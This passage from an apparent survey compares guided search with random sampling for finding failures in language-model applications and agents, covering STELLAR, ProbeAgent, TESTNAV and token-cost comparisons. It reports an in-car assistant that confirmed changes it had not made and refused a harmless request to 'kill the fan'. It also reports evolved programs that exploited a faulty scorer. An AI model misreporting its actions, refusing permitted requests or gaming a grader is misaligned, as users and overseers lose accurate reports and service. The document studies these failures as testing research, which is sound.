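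Choosing from a list is also easier than inventing tests. At least 46 of the 70 scenarios could produce a failure, and each scenario already had a working environment and a known correct result. A search that writes its own tests also has to build the environments and establish the correct results, and the outcome of one test may be little help in predicting the next.

### Searches that write new tests

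Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a tool that writes new questions for language models. It tests question answering rather than agents that act, but it shows how a search can use past failure rates when there is no fixed list. ProbeLLM arranges questions in a tree, in which each new question develops from an earlier one. Part of the search looks for new topics, and part makes small changes to existing questions. To decide which question, v, to develop next, it calculates

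E(v) / N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

where N(v) is the number of questions developed from v, E(v) is the number of those that the model answered wrongly, and N(u) is the corresponding total for v's parent, u. The first term favours questions whose descendants often cause errors. The second favours questions that the search has rarely developed, and β sets the balance between the two.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues allowed ProbeLLM 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. A small Llama model answered 71% to 90% of them wrongly, depending on the benchmark. Its error rates were lower with two earlier tools, at 38% to 67% with AutoDetect and 35% to 46% with PAIR. Both of those tools also use earlier results, so neither is a random-sampling baseline. Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe PAIR as a reference point rather than a strict competitor, because its purpose is to get past a model's safety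 rules. AutoDetect and PAIR also had a different budget from ProbeLLM, with 200 runs each of up to several rounds.

The study had no random baseline. A suitable one would use the same question writer, with the same access to web search and a Python program, but choose at random which earlier questions to develop. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the high error rates come mostly from the writer's ability to produce hard questions. Error rates rose with depth in the tree on four of the five benchmarks, which is some evidence that the search helped. But deeper questions can be variations on ones the model had already answered wrongly, so the rise does not show that the search found new weaknesses.

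The mathematical argument for ProbeLLM also depends on failures clustering. It assumes that a model fails on questions close to a known failure with at least some probability, q. The chance of another failure in n nearby questions is then at least

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This is the formula for random sampling, with q in place of the overall failure rate. Searching near a known failure therefore finds more failures only if q is higher than the failure rate of newly written questions.

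ProbeAgent, a later tool from some of the same researchers, tests agents that edit files, run programs and serve customers. It relies much less on past results. It usually writes a test in the category with the fewest tests so far, whether or not earlier tests in that category failed. When it finds a new kind of failure, it also schedules three related tests that keep the suspected cause but change details such as the data or the output format.

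Huang, Ma and colleagues chose this rule because building each test is expensive, so a search may include only a few dozen. With 30 tests in total and two in a category, the exploration term in a formula like ProbeLLM's is

√(ln 30 / 2) ≈ 1.3.

This term would outweigh even the maximum failure rate of 1 unless the tester gave it a smaller weight. At such small budgets, the formula would mostly choose rarely tested categories, which ProbeAgent's simpler rule does directly.

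ProbeAgent produced 347 test environments and recorded 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and supporting software. Huang, Ma and colleagues did not compare ProbeAgent's choices with random ones, so these figures don't show whether its rule for choosing tests helped. The number of failures is also larger than the number of failed trials, because one trial can contain several errors that are counted separately.

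Unlike competing tools, AIProbe generates tests without guidance. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and draws from every interval, so the tests spread evenly over each range. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) used AIProbe to test agents that control simulated games, robots and aircraft, none of which are language models.

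Mehta and colleagues compared testing 10,000 of these configurations with running two guided fuzzers, CureFuzz and MDPFuzz. Each fuzzer ran for 12 hours from every set of starting configurations and tried many more than 10,000 configurations. The table shows the average number of distinct failures each method found.

| System | AIProbe | CureFuzz | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 53.7 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
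| Cooperative navigation | 139.0 | 85.3 | 52.4 |
| Two-legged walker | 7,880.0 | 658.0 | 126.0 |
| Flappy Bird | 7,277.0 | 1,376.8 | 3,125.0 |
| Lava grid | 6,775.5 | 213,585.4 | 2,160.2 |

AIProbe found more failures than either fuzzer on four of the five systems, even though it tried fewer configurations. The Flappy Bird result is doubtful, because another table in the same paper lists only about 1,240 AIProbe failures for the unmodified agent, fewer than either fuzzer found. The other three results don't show whether guidance helps, because the methods probably drew from different distributions. On the walker, 79% of AIProbe's configurations caused a failure. CureFuzz tried more configurations but found only 658 failures, all distinct, so fewer than 7% of its configurations can have caused one, and the two methods must have tried very different terrain.

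Mehta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write 10,000 configurations in which each agent was likely to fail. They compared these with an equal number from Latin hypercube sampling, and neither method used feedback. On aircraft collision avoidance, GPT-4o's configurations caused about 4,890 failures, compared with about 480 for Latin hypercube sampling. On cooperative navigation, GPT-4o's caused 137 and Latin hypercube sampling's caused 139. For the aircraft, choosing a better distribution therefore caused about ten times as many failures without any guidance, though GPT-4o's configurations covered a much smaller part of the possible settings.

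### Where a random baseline exists and where it is missing

The best evidence for guided search comes from applications such as in-car assistants, where Sorokin and colleagues found that guided methods beat random sampling in nearly all of 18 set-ups. So some language-model applications give a search a usable signal. An agent that takes many steps and changes a database may be harder to search, because an early change in its behaviour can affect everything that follows.

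Comparisons with other fuzzers can be misleading if those fuzzers produce poor inputs. *FLARE* covered more behaviour than three other fuzzers, but two of them changed individual bytes, which often broke the format that the agents needed to communicate. The third generated meaningful requests and did much better than those two on most measures. Monkey has a similar disadvantage on Android because its random taps can miss every button. A random baseline for an agent should therefore use valid requests and realistic tool responses.

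Tool faults would be good for comparing guided and random search, because a tester can control exactly when they occur. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies faults in the messages between cooperating agents, using a catalogue of fault types. Neither that study nor Gupta's random fault injection uses the result of one trial to choose the next fault. A direct test would give both methods the same tasks, possible faults and number of trials, so that they differed only in whether they used earlier results.

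### Chance failures and confirmation runs

Even with a fair baseline, chance can make a guided search look as if it has found something. Suppose a tester runs 100 configurations three times each, and every configuration has a true failure rate of 10%. The probability that a given configuration fails at least twice is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

On average, about three of the 100 configurations will therefore fail at least twice. They will appear to fail 67% or 100% of the time, although they are no worse than the others. The chance that at least one configuration looks this bad is about 94%.

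As with flaky driving simulators, an evolutionary search would probably create variations of these unlucky configurations. If the variations also fail 10% of the time, the search will find no more failures than random sampling, but it will explore fewer kinds of configuration. The tester may also report three serious weaknesses that don't exist. A tester who picks out the worst results from random sampling will make the same mistake.

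The solution is to rerun the selected configurations and judge them only on the new trials. The original trials are biased because the tester selected configurations that had failed in them. If a configuration with a true failure rate of 10% fails twice in its first three trials and once in ten new ones, combining the results gives an estimate of 23%, while the new trials alone give 10%.

Now suppose that five of the 100 configurations really fail 60% of the time and the other 95 fail 10% of the time. After three trials each, the tester selects every configuration that failed at least twice. On average, this selects 3.2 of the five worse configurations and 2.7 of the others, which failed twice or more by chance. The tester then runs each selected configuration ten more times and keeps those that fail at least four times.

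| Stage | Configurations with a 60% failure rate | Configurations with a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 95 |
| Selected after three trials | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Confirmed by ten new trials | 3.1 | 0.03 |

The confirmation takes about 59 trials in addition to the original 300 and removes almost all the false leads, but it cannot recover real weaknesses that the first stage missed. The extra trials should count towards the budget, since the tester needs them to know whether the search succeeded.

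Thompson sampling does some of this automatically. If it retests a configuration that failed by chance, the new results will usually lower that configuration's estimated failure rate. The estimate also depends on the starting distribution. Starting from Beta(1, 1), two failures in three trials give an estimate of 60%. If the tester already knows that most configurations fail about 10% of the time, Beta(1, 9) is a better start, and the same results give 23%.

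A configuration that sometimes fails can also pass every trial by chance. One that fails 10% of the time has a 53% chance of passing six trials in a row and a 17% chance of passing 17. Some of the 24 airline scenarios that never failed may therefore still be able to fail. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials and no failures is unexamined rather than safe.

More trials will not reveal that a task is impossible, because an impossible task fails every time. Mehta and colleagues used a separate planning program to check which of AIProbe's tasks could be solved. On the lava grid, about 6,800 of the 10,000 tasks had no solution, and the unmodified agent solved all the others. All the failures that AIProbe found for that agent were therefore on impossible tasks. CureFuzz found many more failures, but most of those were probably on impossible tasks too.

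Automatically written tests are often faulty. ProbeAgent's checks rejected 987 of 1,451 attempts to build a test. In 565 attempts, a reviewing model found that an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. When Huang, Ma and colleagues examined 20 of the accepted environments by hand, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an unclear output format. If 5% of tests are impossible and the rest fail 10% of the time, about a third of the failures in a random sample will come from the impossible ones. A search that returns to whatever fails most often will raise that share. The tester therefore needs both repeated trials and, as ProbeAgent requires, a reference solution that passes each test.

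ProbeAgent's related tests also check whether the agent makes the same mistake in other circumstances. Of 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had too few related tests to judge. The mistake never recurred for 48, recurred in at least two-thirds of the related tests for 20, and recurred less often for 26. A failure that does not recur may have happened by chance, may have been wrongly explained, or may be specific to the original task. Rerunning the original configuration would help to separate the first possibility from the other two.

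## One failure, many kinds of failure, or a failure rate

One failing configuration shows that an agent can fail, but testers usually want to know more. A developer repairing the agent wants to see as many kinds of failure as possible, while a manager deciding whether to release it wants to know how often customers will run into one. A search that suits one of these aims can do badly on another. Searching near known weak spots helps to find a failure quickly, but a search for many kinds of failure has to leave each weak spot once it has found it. Estimating a failure rate requires trials that represent the conditions the rate describes.

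### Failure counts in the STELLAR experiments

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) introduced an evolutionary search, also called STELLAR, for requests that make language-model applications fail. The search concentrates on whatever has failed most so far. In September 2026, Sorokin and colleagues published a larger study with two new versions, STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS, which also look for variety.

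The September study covers five systems. SafeQA is a language model on its own, tested with safety prompts. NaviQA-I and NaviQA-II recommend places to drivers, and CarQA-I and CarQA-II operate a car's windows, lights and heating. The systems numbered II come from BMW, and those numbered I are open-source versions. Sorokin and colleagues combined the systems with eight language models to make 18 set-ups, and ran each search method six times on each set-up, for two hours at a time. They report over a million tests in total, although 576 runs of about 900 tests each would be only about half that.

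STELLAR describes each request by a list of features, such as the type of place, the minimum rating, the politeness of the wording and whether the speaker drops words, and converts the list into numbers. A feature with a natural order gets evenly spaced values, so minimum ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Types of place have no order, so each gets an arbitrary whole number. STELLAR crosses and mutates these lists, then has a language model write each one as a sentence. There are about 11.7 million possible lists for navigation and about 1.9 billion for car control.

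On the navigation and car systems, every trial gets two scores between 0 and 1. A language model judge scores the reply, and a program scores how well the recommended place or the car's final settings match the request. The trial counts as a failure if either score is below 0.75. The search tries to lower these same scores, so it gets a far more direct signal than the booking agent's database check would give. But it can also find trials that count as failures only because the judge scored them wrongly. On navigation replies, the judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.71 against human ratings.

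STELLAR-D adds an archive of failing requests. A new failure enters the archive only if its embedding is far enough from those of the requests already there. Each new request gets an extra score for its distance from the nearest one in the archive. Random requests replace the weakest members of the population. STELLAR-DS chooses each replacement by drawing a batch of random requests and taking the one farthest from the archive, much as adaptive random testing does.

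The random baseline picks features at random but uses the same writer, judge and time limit. The table gives the number of failures per two-hour run, averaged over the language models.

| System | Random | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 77 | 207 | 115 | 120 |
| NaviQA-I | 50 | 136 | 89 | 91 |
| NaviQA-II | 125 | 196 | 143 | 147 |
| CarQA-I | 25 | 90 | 56 | 50 |

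On these four systems, plain STELLAR found between 1.6 and 3.6 times as many failures as random sampling. The two versions that look for variety found fewer than plain STELLAR but more than random sampling.

On CarQA-II, Sorokin and colleagues report significantly higher failure rates for the guided methods only with GPT-4o. Even there, the two variety-seeking versions found 293 and 278 failures, close to random sampling's 281. With GPT-5, STELLAR-D found 31 failures per run and random sampling found 32, whereas on CarQA-I with the same model, STELLAR-D found 91 and random sampling found 40. An advantage on an open-source version may therefore not carry over to the industrial system it stands for, even when the two systems do the same job and the tester varies the same features.

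The CarQA-I results also show how much the choice of unguided baseline can matter. Sorokin and colleagues tested a combinatorial method that doesn't use earlier results and is designed to include every combination of values for any four features. It found 57 failures per run, more than twice as many as random sampling and about as many as STELLAR-D.

### More failures but fewer kinds

To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled all the methods' failures in a set-up and grouped them into clusters with similar requests and replies. They then drew as many failures from each method as the method with the fewest had found. A method's coverage is the share of clusters that appear in its sample, averaged over 20 draws.

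| System | Random | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 65% | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| NaviQA-I | 82% | 75% | 84% | 86% |
| NaviQA-II | 94% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| CarQA-I | 54% | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| CarQA-II | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 78% | 72% | 77% | 78% |

Plain STELLAR found the most failures on the first four systems but had the lowest average coverage of these methods. STELLAR-DS matched random sampling's average coverage, and on the two navigation systems it did better on both coverage and failure counts. Random sampling had the widest coverage on SafeQA and CarQA-I. The combinatorial method did very well on CarQA-I by number of failures but covered only 28% of the clusters there.

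Coverage ignores how evenly the failures are spread, so Sorokin and colleagues also calculated normalized entropy,

H = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ / ln K,

where qₖ is the share of failures in cluster k and K is the number of clusters. If 50 failures fall evenly into ten clusters, H is 1. If 41 fall into one cluster and one into each of the others, coverage is still 100% but H is only 0.38. On a scale from 0 to 100, plain STELLAR averaged 85, and random sampling and STELLAR-DS both averaged 89.

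Comparing equal-sized samples of failures shows how varied each method's failures are, but not how many kinds it found in two hours. Suppose random sampling finds 50 failures, five of each of ten kinds. A guided search finds 150 failures of 12 kinds, with 24 of each of six common kinds and one of each of six rare ones. A sample of 50 of those 150 will contain the six common kinds but, on average, only two of the rare ones. Random sampling therefore wins by ten kinds to eight on this measure, although a tester using the guided search would keep all 150 failures and see 12 kinds.

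The original STELLAR study did count every failure that each method found. Plain STELLAR covered a larger share of the clusters than random sampling in three of ten set-ups, the same share in three and a smaller share in four. The three set-ups where it covered more all used GPT-5-Chat, the model hardest to make fail. On NaviQA-I with that model, for example, STELLAR covered 96% of the clusters and random sampling covered 87%. Random sampling can't cover many clusters if it finds few failures. But with models that failed more often, plain STELLAR sometimes covered fewer clusters despite finding many more failures. The two studies also used different clustering methods and mostly different models, so differences in sampling may not fully explain why their results differ.

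Failures in different clusters may need the same repair. For CarQA-II with GPT-5, Sorokin and colleagues showed a BMW expert 20 tests from each cluster. The expert recommended merging related clusters, which left six kinds of failure. In the most common kind, the assistant carried out only part of a request. In others, it confirmed changes it had not made, changed settings nobody had mentioned, or refused a harmless request to "kill the fan". A method can therefore raise its coverage by finding new wordings that trigger the same fault. This may favour the two variety-seeking versions, because they try to spread out the embeddings of their requests, and the clusters are built partly from request embeddings.

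### Covering the region where a parking system fails

STELLAR uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that can optimize several scores at once. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The tests that no other test dominates form the Pareto front, and NSGA-II moves its population towards that front. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) argues that this makes such algorithms poor at covering all the circumstances in which a system fails. With two scores, the front is at most a line, while the failures fill an area, so a search that closes in on the front will leave much of that area unexplored.

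This argument is about where the search ends up, but a tester also keeps the failures found along the way. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati therefore counted those too when they tested an industrial valet-parking system in a simulator. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. The tester controls the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts walking. Two scores measure how close the car comes to the pedestrian and how fast it is going at that point.

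With only three settings, they could map the failures in advance. They simulated 25 values of each setting in every combination, which made 15,625 simulations, and 558 of them failed. They then gave each search method 2,000 trials, repeated this ten times, and calculated

CID = (1/|Z|) Σ d(z),

where Z is the set of known failures and d(z) is the distance from known failure z to the nearest failure that the method found. A low value means that the method left no large part of the failure region unexplored.

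Random sampling averaged 0.073, NSGA-II averaged 0.231, and OMOPSO, which imitates a swarm, averaged 0.106. A version of NSGA-II with an archive and random replacements, like those in STELLAR-D, averaged 0.153, so looking for variety helped, but the average was still about twice that of random sampling. In one run, NSGA-II found 429 failures that were bunched together, while random sampling found 89 that were scattered across the whole region.

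NSGA-II still found a first failure sooner, in 1.5 iterations on average compared with 5 for random sampling. Under the strictest of three definitions of failure, which only 62 of the 15,625 simulations met, it needed 3.4 iterations and random sampling needed 10. Random sampling's lead in coverage was then no longer statistically significant, and one of its runs found only ten failures. Its coverage advantage may therefore disappear when failures are rare, for the same reason that STELLAR caught up on GPT-5-Chat.

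The only other system in the study was a classifier of handwritten digits. Random sampling covered the classifier's failures significantly better than every guided method under all three definitions, but between 18% and 27% of the grid failed, so this was an easy case for random sampling. Earlier driving studies reached different conclusions about the variety of failures. As Sorokin, Safin and Nejati note, one found that a genetic algorithm's failures were more varied than random sampling's, as measured by the average distance between failures. Another measured the overlap between tests and found that random sampling produced more variety than NSGA-II.

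### When the trade-off is the goal

NSGA-II does much better when the tester wants the Pareto front itself. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) used it in *TESTNAV* to look for damaged inputs that mislead image, text and code models. For images, they combined noise, blur, brightness changes and pixelation, each at one of six levels, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. They wanted settings that reduce a model's performance as much as possible while keeping the inputs close to the originals. More damage usually means less resemblance, so the best trade-offs form a front of 12 to 30 settings, depending on the data and the measure of resemblance.

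Arif and colleagues tested all 1,296 settings to find each front, then measured how soon each search recovered it. A search's score is the share of the front it has found, averaged over every number of tested settings from 1 to 1,296. Random sampling without repeats finds the front at a steady pace, so it should score about 0.5. In eight comparisons it scored between 0.49 and 0.53, while TESTNAV scored between 0.65 and 0.73.

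TESTNAV needed between 35.8% and 89.3% of the settings to recover a whole front. For a front of 27 settings, random sampling would need about 96% on average (1,250 of 1,296), so TESTNAV needed far fewer settings in its best case but only slightly fewer in its worst.

Several features of the task made guidance effective. The levels are ordered, so a slightly stronger blur usually has a slightly larger effect, and settings close to a good one are worth trying. Each setting's scores are averaged over 164 to 10,000 inputs, which removes much of the chance variation that misleads a search based on single trials. Most importantly, the two scores define the front, so TESTNAV was searching for what the experiment measured. In the parking study, NSGA-II was also moving towards the front, but the experiment measured how well it covered the whole area of failures.

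Guided search can do badly when its score differs from its aim. In a further test, Arif and colleagues ran the same search with the drop in the model's performance as its only score. The result was between 0.19 and 0.38, well below that of random sampling, because the search concentrated on badly damaged inputs and missed the rest of the front.

The comparison may make TESTNAV look slightly better than it is, because Arif and colleagues chose its parameters by trying 64 combinations on the same benchmarks. In five of the eight comparisons, a simpler guided search that combined the two scores into one did better than TESTNAV. One of these simpler searches scored below random sampling on images. None of the tested systems was an agent, and few agent tests have such a small set of ordered settings.

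### Variety from a broader distribution

Random sampling can also become more varied without guidance. Feldt and Poulding (2017), in *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, generated arithmetic expressions that a calculator program might read, aiming to cover as many combinations of length and number of digits as possible. The range they chose had 1,152 combinations, though some are impossible because an expression can't have more digits than characters.

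The generator has adjustable probabilities, such as the chance that a number is replaced by another expression in brackets. Choosing these probabilities at random once and keeping them covered 39.6% of the combinations. Choosing new ones for every expression raised coverage to 49.1%, and a more flexible generator raised it to 52.2%. Hill climbing, which makes small changes to the probabilities and keeps those that lead to less-visited combinations, covered 52.7% with the same flexible generator.

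Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from drawing on a wider range of distributions. Hill climbing was faster, however, taking 236 seconds compared with 980 for the random version that reached 52.2%. Another random version, which changed the probabilities less often but replaced them at once if they produced an unusable expression, took 349 seconds. Feldt and Poulding conclude that random sampling can be "surprisingly effective" at creating variety. They did not run any program on the expressions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra variety would have exposed more failures.

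For the booking agent, the equivalent would be to give the language model that writes the requests several different prompts instead of one.

### Why a count of finds is not a failure rate

A guided search chooses configurations because they seem likely to fail, so the share of its trials that fail is a poor estimate of how often the system fails. In the parking study, 3.6% of the configurations on the evenly spaced grid failed. A single run of random sampling found 89 failures, or 4.5% of its trials, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, while a single run of NSGA-II found 429, or 21%.

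No fixed correction would solve this, because the ratio between NSGA-II's failure rate and the grid's depends on how well the search works on each problem. NSGA-II's 21% is six times the grid's figure. Under the strictest definition of failure, 5.6% of NSGA-II's trials were failures, which is 14 times the grid's 0.4%.

For the same reason, a guided search can rank two systems wrongly. On SafeQA, random sampling found 21 failures per run for the model GPT-OSS-120B and 51 for Gemma4-E4B, so GPT-OSS-120B failed less often on randomly drawn requests. Plain STELLAR reversed the order, finding 155 failures per run for GPT-OSS-120B and 99 for Gemma4-E4B. The larger count for GPT-OSS-120B shows only that its failures were easier for STELLAR to find.

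With random draws from a stated distribution, every trial has the same chance of failing, p, so the share of failures is a fair estimate of p for that distribution only. The 3.6% failure rate in the parking study is for speeds and starting times that are all equally likely, and real pedestrians may behave differently. Random sampling also can't correct a poor oracle. If the judge marks good replies as failures, the estimate will include those mistakes.

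Random trials are informative even if none of them fails. The highest failure rate at which n independent trials would still all pass 5% of the time comes from setting

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so that p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound is 0.99%, or about 1%.

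The rule does not apply to 300 trials of a guided search or to 300 repetitions of one configuration. A guided search may use its trials on scenarios that look promising but never produce a failure, as MORLOT did when it repeatedly searched for ways to make the car hit fixed objects.

If some trials do fail, the estimated failure rate is often less certain than testers expect. Three failures in 300 random trials give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. If one version of an agent fails three of 300 trials and another fails six of 300, the two could easily be equally reliable.

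### Correcting for a known bias

If a tester deliberately tries some configurations more often than customers would, they can still estimate the real failure rate by weighting the results with importance sampling.

Suppose that groups make 10% of real bookings, but the tester gives them half of 1,000 random trials. The booking agent fails in 50 of the 500 trials with groups and in 5 of the 500 with individuals. The raw failure rate is 5.5%. To correct it, the tester divides each type's share of real bookings by its share of the trials. Each failure with a group gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each failure with an individual gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The corrected estimate is

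(50 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8) / 1,000 = 0.019,

or 1.9%.

With the extra group trials, the tester found 55 failures, whereas 1,000 draws that imitated real use would have produced about 19. But the extra trials barely made the estimate of the failure rate more precise. Its standard error is about 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for ordinary draws, because most of the uncertainty comes from the five failures with individuals, each of which is weighted nine times as heavily as a failure with a group.

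The correction works because the tester decided how often to draw each type of booking. In an evolutionary search, the chance of trying a configuration depends on everything that happened earlier in the run, and usually nobody can calculate it. The cross-entropy method avoids this problem by always drawing from a distribution that the tester can write down. Requests from a language model with a fixed prompt give a fair estimate of the failure rate for that prompt, but the tester can't convert it into a rate for real customers without knowing how likely the model was to write each request.

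A tester who needs both a failure rate and a variety of failures can split the budget. Out of 1,000 trials, the first 300 could be random draws that imitate real use, and the other 700 could be a guided search that starts from their results. The tester would estimate the failure rate from the first 300 alone.

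## Comparing methods at equal cost

Many of the comparisons so far gave every method the same number of trials. But a guided trial often takes more compute than a random one, because choosing what to try next also takes compute, so methods given the same number of trials may use different amounts in total. The more trials the guidance saves, the more compute each guided trial can use before random sampling becomes more efficient.

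### How much slower a systematic test can be

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculate this limit for an idealized case. They divide a program's inputs into k classes. Either every input in a class reveals the same error or none reveals an error, and nobody knows in advance which classes contain errors. Random testing draws inputs uniformly, so it may hit some classes many times and miss others. The systematic method tests each class once, in random order. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units, including the time to run the program and check the result.

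The first goal is to reach a degree of confidence x, which means that the classes tested so far contain a share x of all inputs. If the classes are the same size, the systematic method needs xk tests, which take cxk units of time. Random testing needs n tests, where

1 − (1 − 1/k)^n = x, so n ≈ −k ln(1 − x).

The two methods therefore take equally long when

c ≈ −ln(1 − x) / x.

If the sizes differ, random testing can take much longer to reach the small classes, so the systematic method may be able to afford a higher cost. Böhme and Paul prove that, for any mixture of sizes and any x above about 63%, random testing is faster on average once c exceeds about

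1 / (e · x · (1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718.

| Confidence x | Break-even c, equal classes | Upper bound on c, any classes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 368 |

Suppose a program has 100 classes of equal size, a random test takes 10 milliseconds, and the tester wants 90% confidence. The systematic method needs 90 tests. Random testing needs about 230, which take 2.3 seconds, so the systematic method is faster only if its tests average less than about 25 milliseconds each. A tester who didn't know the class sizes could say only that random testing is faster if a systematic test takes more than 41 milliseconds.

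A method whose cost exceeds the general bound will lose on average, but one below the bound may lose too. In simulations with 1,000 classes and four mixtures of class sizes, the break-even cost for 99% confidence never exceeded 7, although the bound is 37.

The second goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. If n random tests fit into that time, and the smallest class with an error contains a share q of all inputs, the systematic method can match random testing only if

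c ≤ n / (k · (1 − (1 − q)^n)).

This limit can be much higher. In one simulation where most classes were tiny, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could have taken about 100 times as long per test and still found as many errors in the same total time.

Böhme and Paul also propose combining the two methods. The tester starts with random testing, which finds new classes quickly at first, and switches to the other method when the expected wait for the next new class exceeds c. With equal classes and c = 5, the tester switches after random testing has found 80% of the classes. In the simulations, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both.

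In the model, c is constant, but in distance-based adaptive random testing it rises with every test. Biagiola and colleagues found that on web applications the distance-based method was ahead of random testing early on but behind by the end, the reverse of the order in the model.

Two other assumptions matter more for agents. The model assumes that an input that fails once will always fail, which is often untrue of agents. It also assumes that the systematic method has no information about where the errors are. A guided search with a good fitness signal has such information, so the bound does not apply to it. In the earlier example with six settings, each guided trial could have used 16,000 times the resources of a random one without losing the advantage. The bound is therefore most useful for methods that only spread tests out or avoid repeats.

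### Tokens per proposal

The strongest recent evidence on how guided search and random sampling compare at equal cost comes from studies where language models search for better programs rather than for agent failures. In guided search, the model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model edits some of the best to produce new ones. The usual baseline is independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from the task description alone. Researchers generally let both methods generate the same number of programs.

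Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how many tokens those proposals used. They analysed 600 logged runs of 200 proposals each, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs per combination. For the baseline, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task from the same model, GPT-5 mini.

An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, one proposal used about as many tokens as six samples. The prompt for an evolutionary proposal includes the program to be edited and some earlier programs, and it grows as the search proceeds, so giving both methods the same number of model calls would not equalize their token use.

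The table shows by how much the best evolved program beat the best independent sample, with the range across the three methods. These figures exclude programs that exploited faults in the scoring.

| Task | Samples for the price of one proposal | Lead at equal proposals | Lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (a geometry problem) | 6.0 | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
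| Packing circles in a square | 4.6 | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 4.8 | About 0% | About 0% |

At equal tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations and was slightly behind sampling in one. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that a good program for this problem leaves room for many further improvements, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit.

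Evolution's average lead fell only from 9% to 7% when the comparison switched from equal proposals to equal tokens. Sampling got more attempts under equal tokens but gained little from them, because its best score had almost stopped rising. The last doubling of the number of samples improved that score by 3.6% on the data-transfer task and by less than 1.5% on each of the others.

Checking the programs led to a much larger correction. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method at first appeared to score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. Its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the scorer accepted it. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and required all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. This exploit produced the top score in only three of the 120 evolutionary runs on that task, but selection then spread it, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring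 distinct programs all used it. A search for agent failures could multiply an oracle's mistakes in the same way.

The comparison probably also underestimates evolution. Oved and colleagues stopped it at the largest budget their independent samples could cover, between 28 and 48 million tokens, so it used only about a fifth of the evolutionary logs. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, so the researchers describe its measured leads as lower bounds.

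Evolution's lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its lead at equal tokens averaged 30% on the three scheduling and planning tasks and was between 53% and 59% on data transfers. Proposals still used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as samples.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of dollar cost, because providers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes. Many of the extra tokens in an evolutionary proposal are earlier programs that the model reads, so the difference in dollars may be less than sixfold.

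### Simple baselines and simple guidance

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared methods by giving each one $20 of model calls on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary tool, on four of the nine. A second baseline matched or beat it on six. This baseline showed the model three programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those in the previous round that had run without errors.

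The second baseline uses earlier results, so it is a simple guided search rather than random sampling. Its success suggests that much of ShinkaEvolve's complexity added little on the nine mathematical problems, though ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each. The result does not show that feedback is useless. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, the same baseline matched or beat a specialized tool on six, while independent sampling did so on only two.

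Some of the difference between tools comes from their prompts. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with its own prompt, which contains expert hints, but in one of three with a plain prompt. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave all methods the same plain prompts in their main comparison. Giving the two baselines the expert prompt made their results worse, so even a shared prompt may make the comparison unfair if it was written for one method.

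Two later papers found that guidance beat repeated sampling. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) repeatedly ask a model to edit the best program found so far. With three runs per method, this approach did best on two mathematical problems and made no significant difference on a third. Nearly all the more elaborate mechanisms they tried, such as keeping an archive or encouraging variety, made the results worse.

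The comparison matched the methods by the number of programs the model wrote, not by tokens. This is less of a concern than usual because the repeated-sampling baseline also edits a program, the original one, so both prompts contain code. However, the best program may grow longer during the search.

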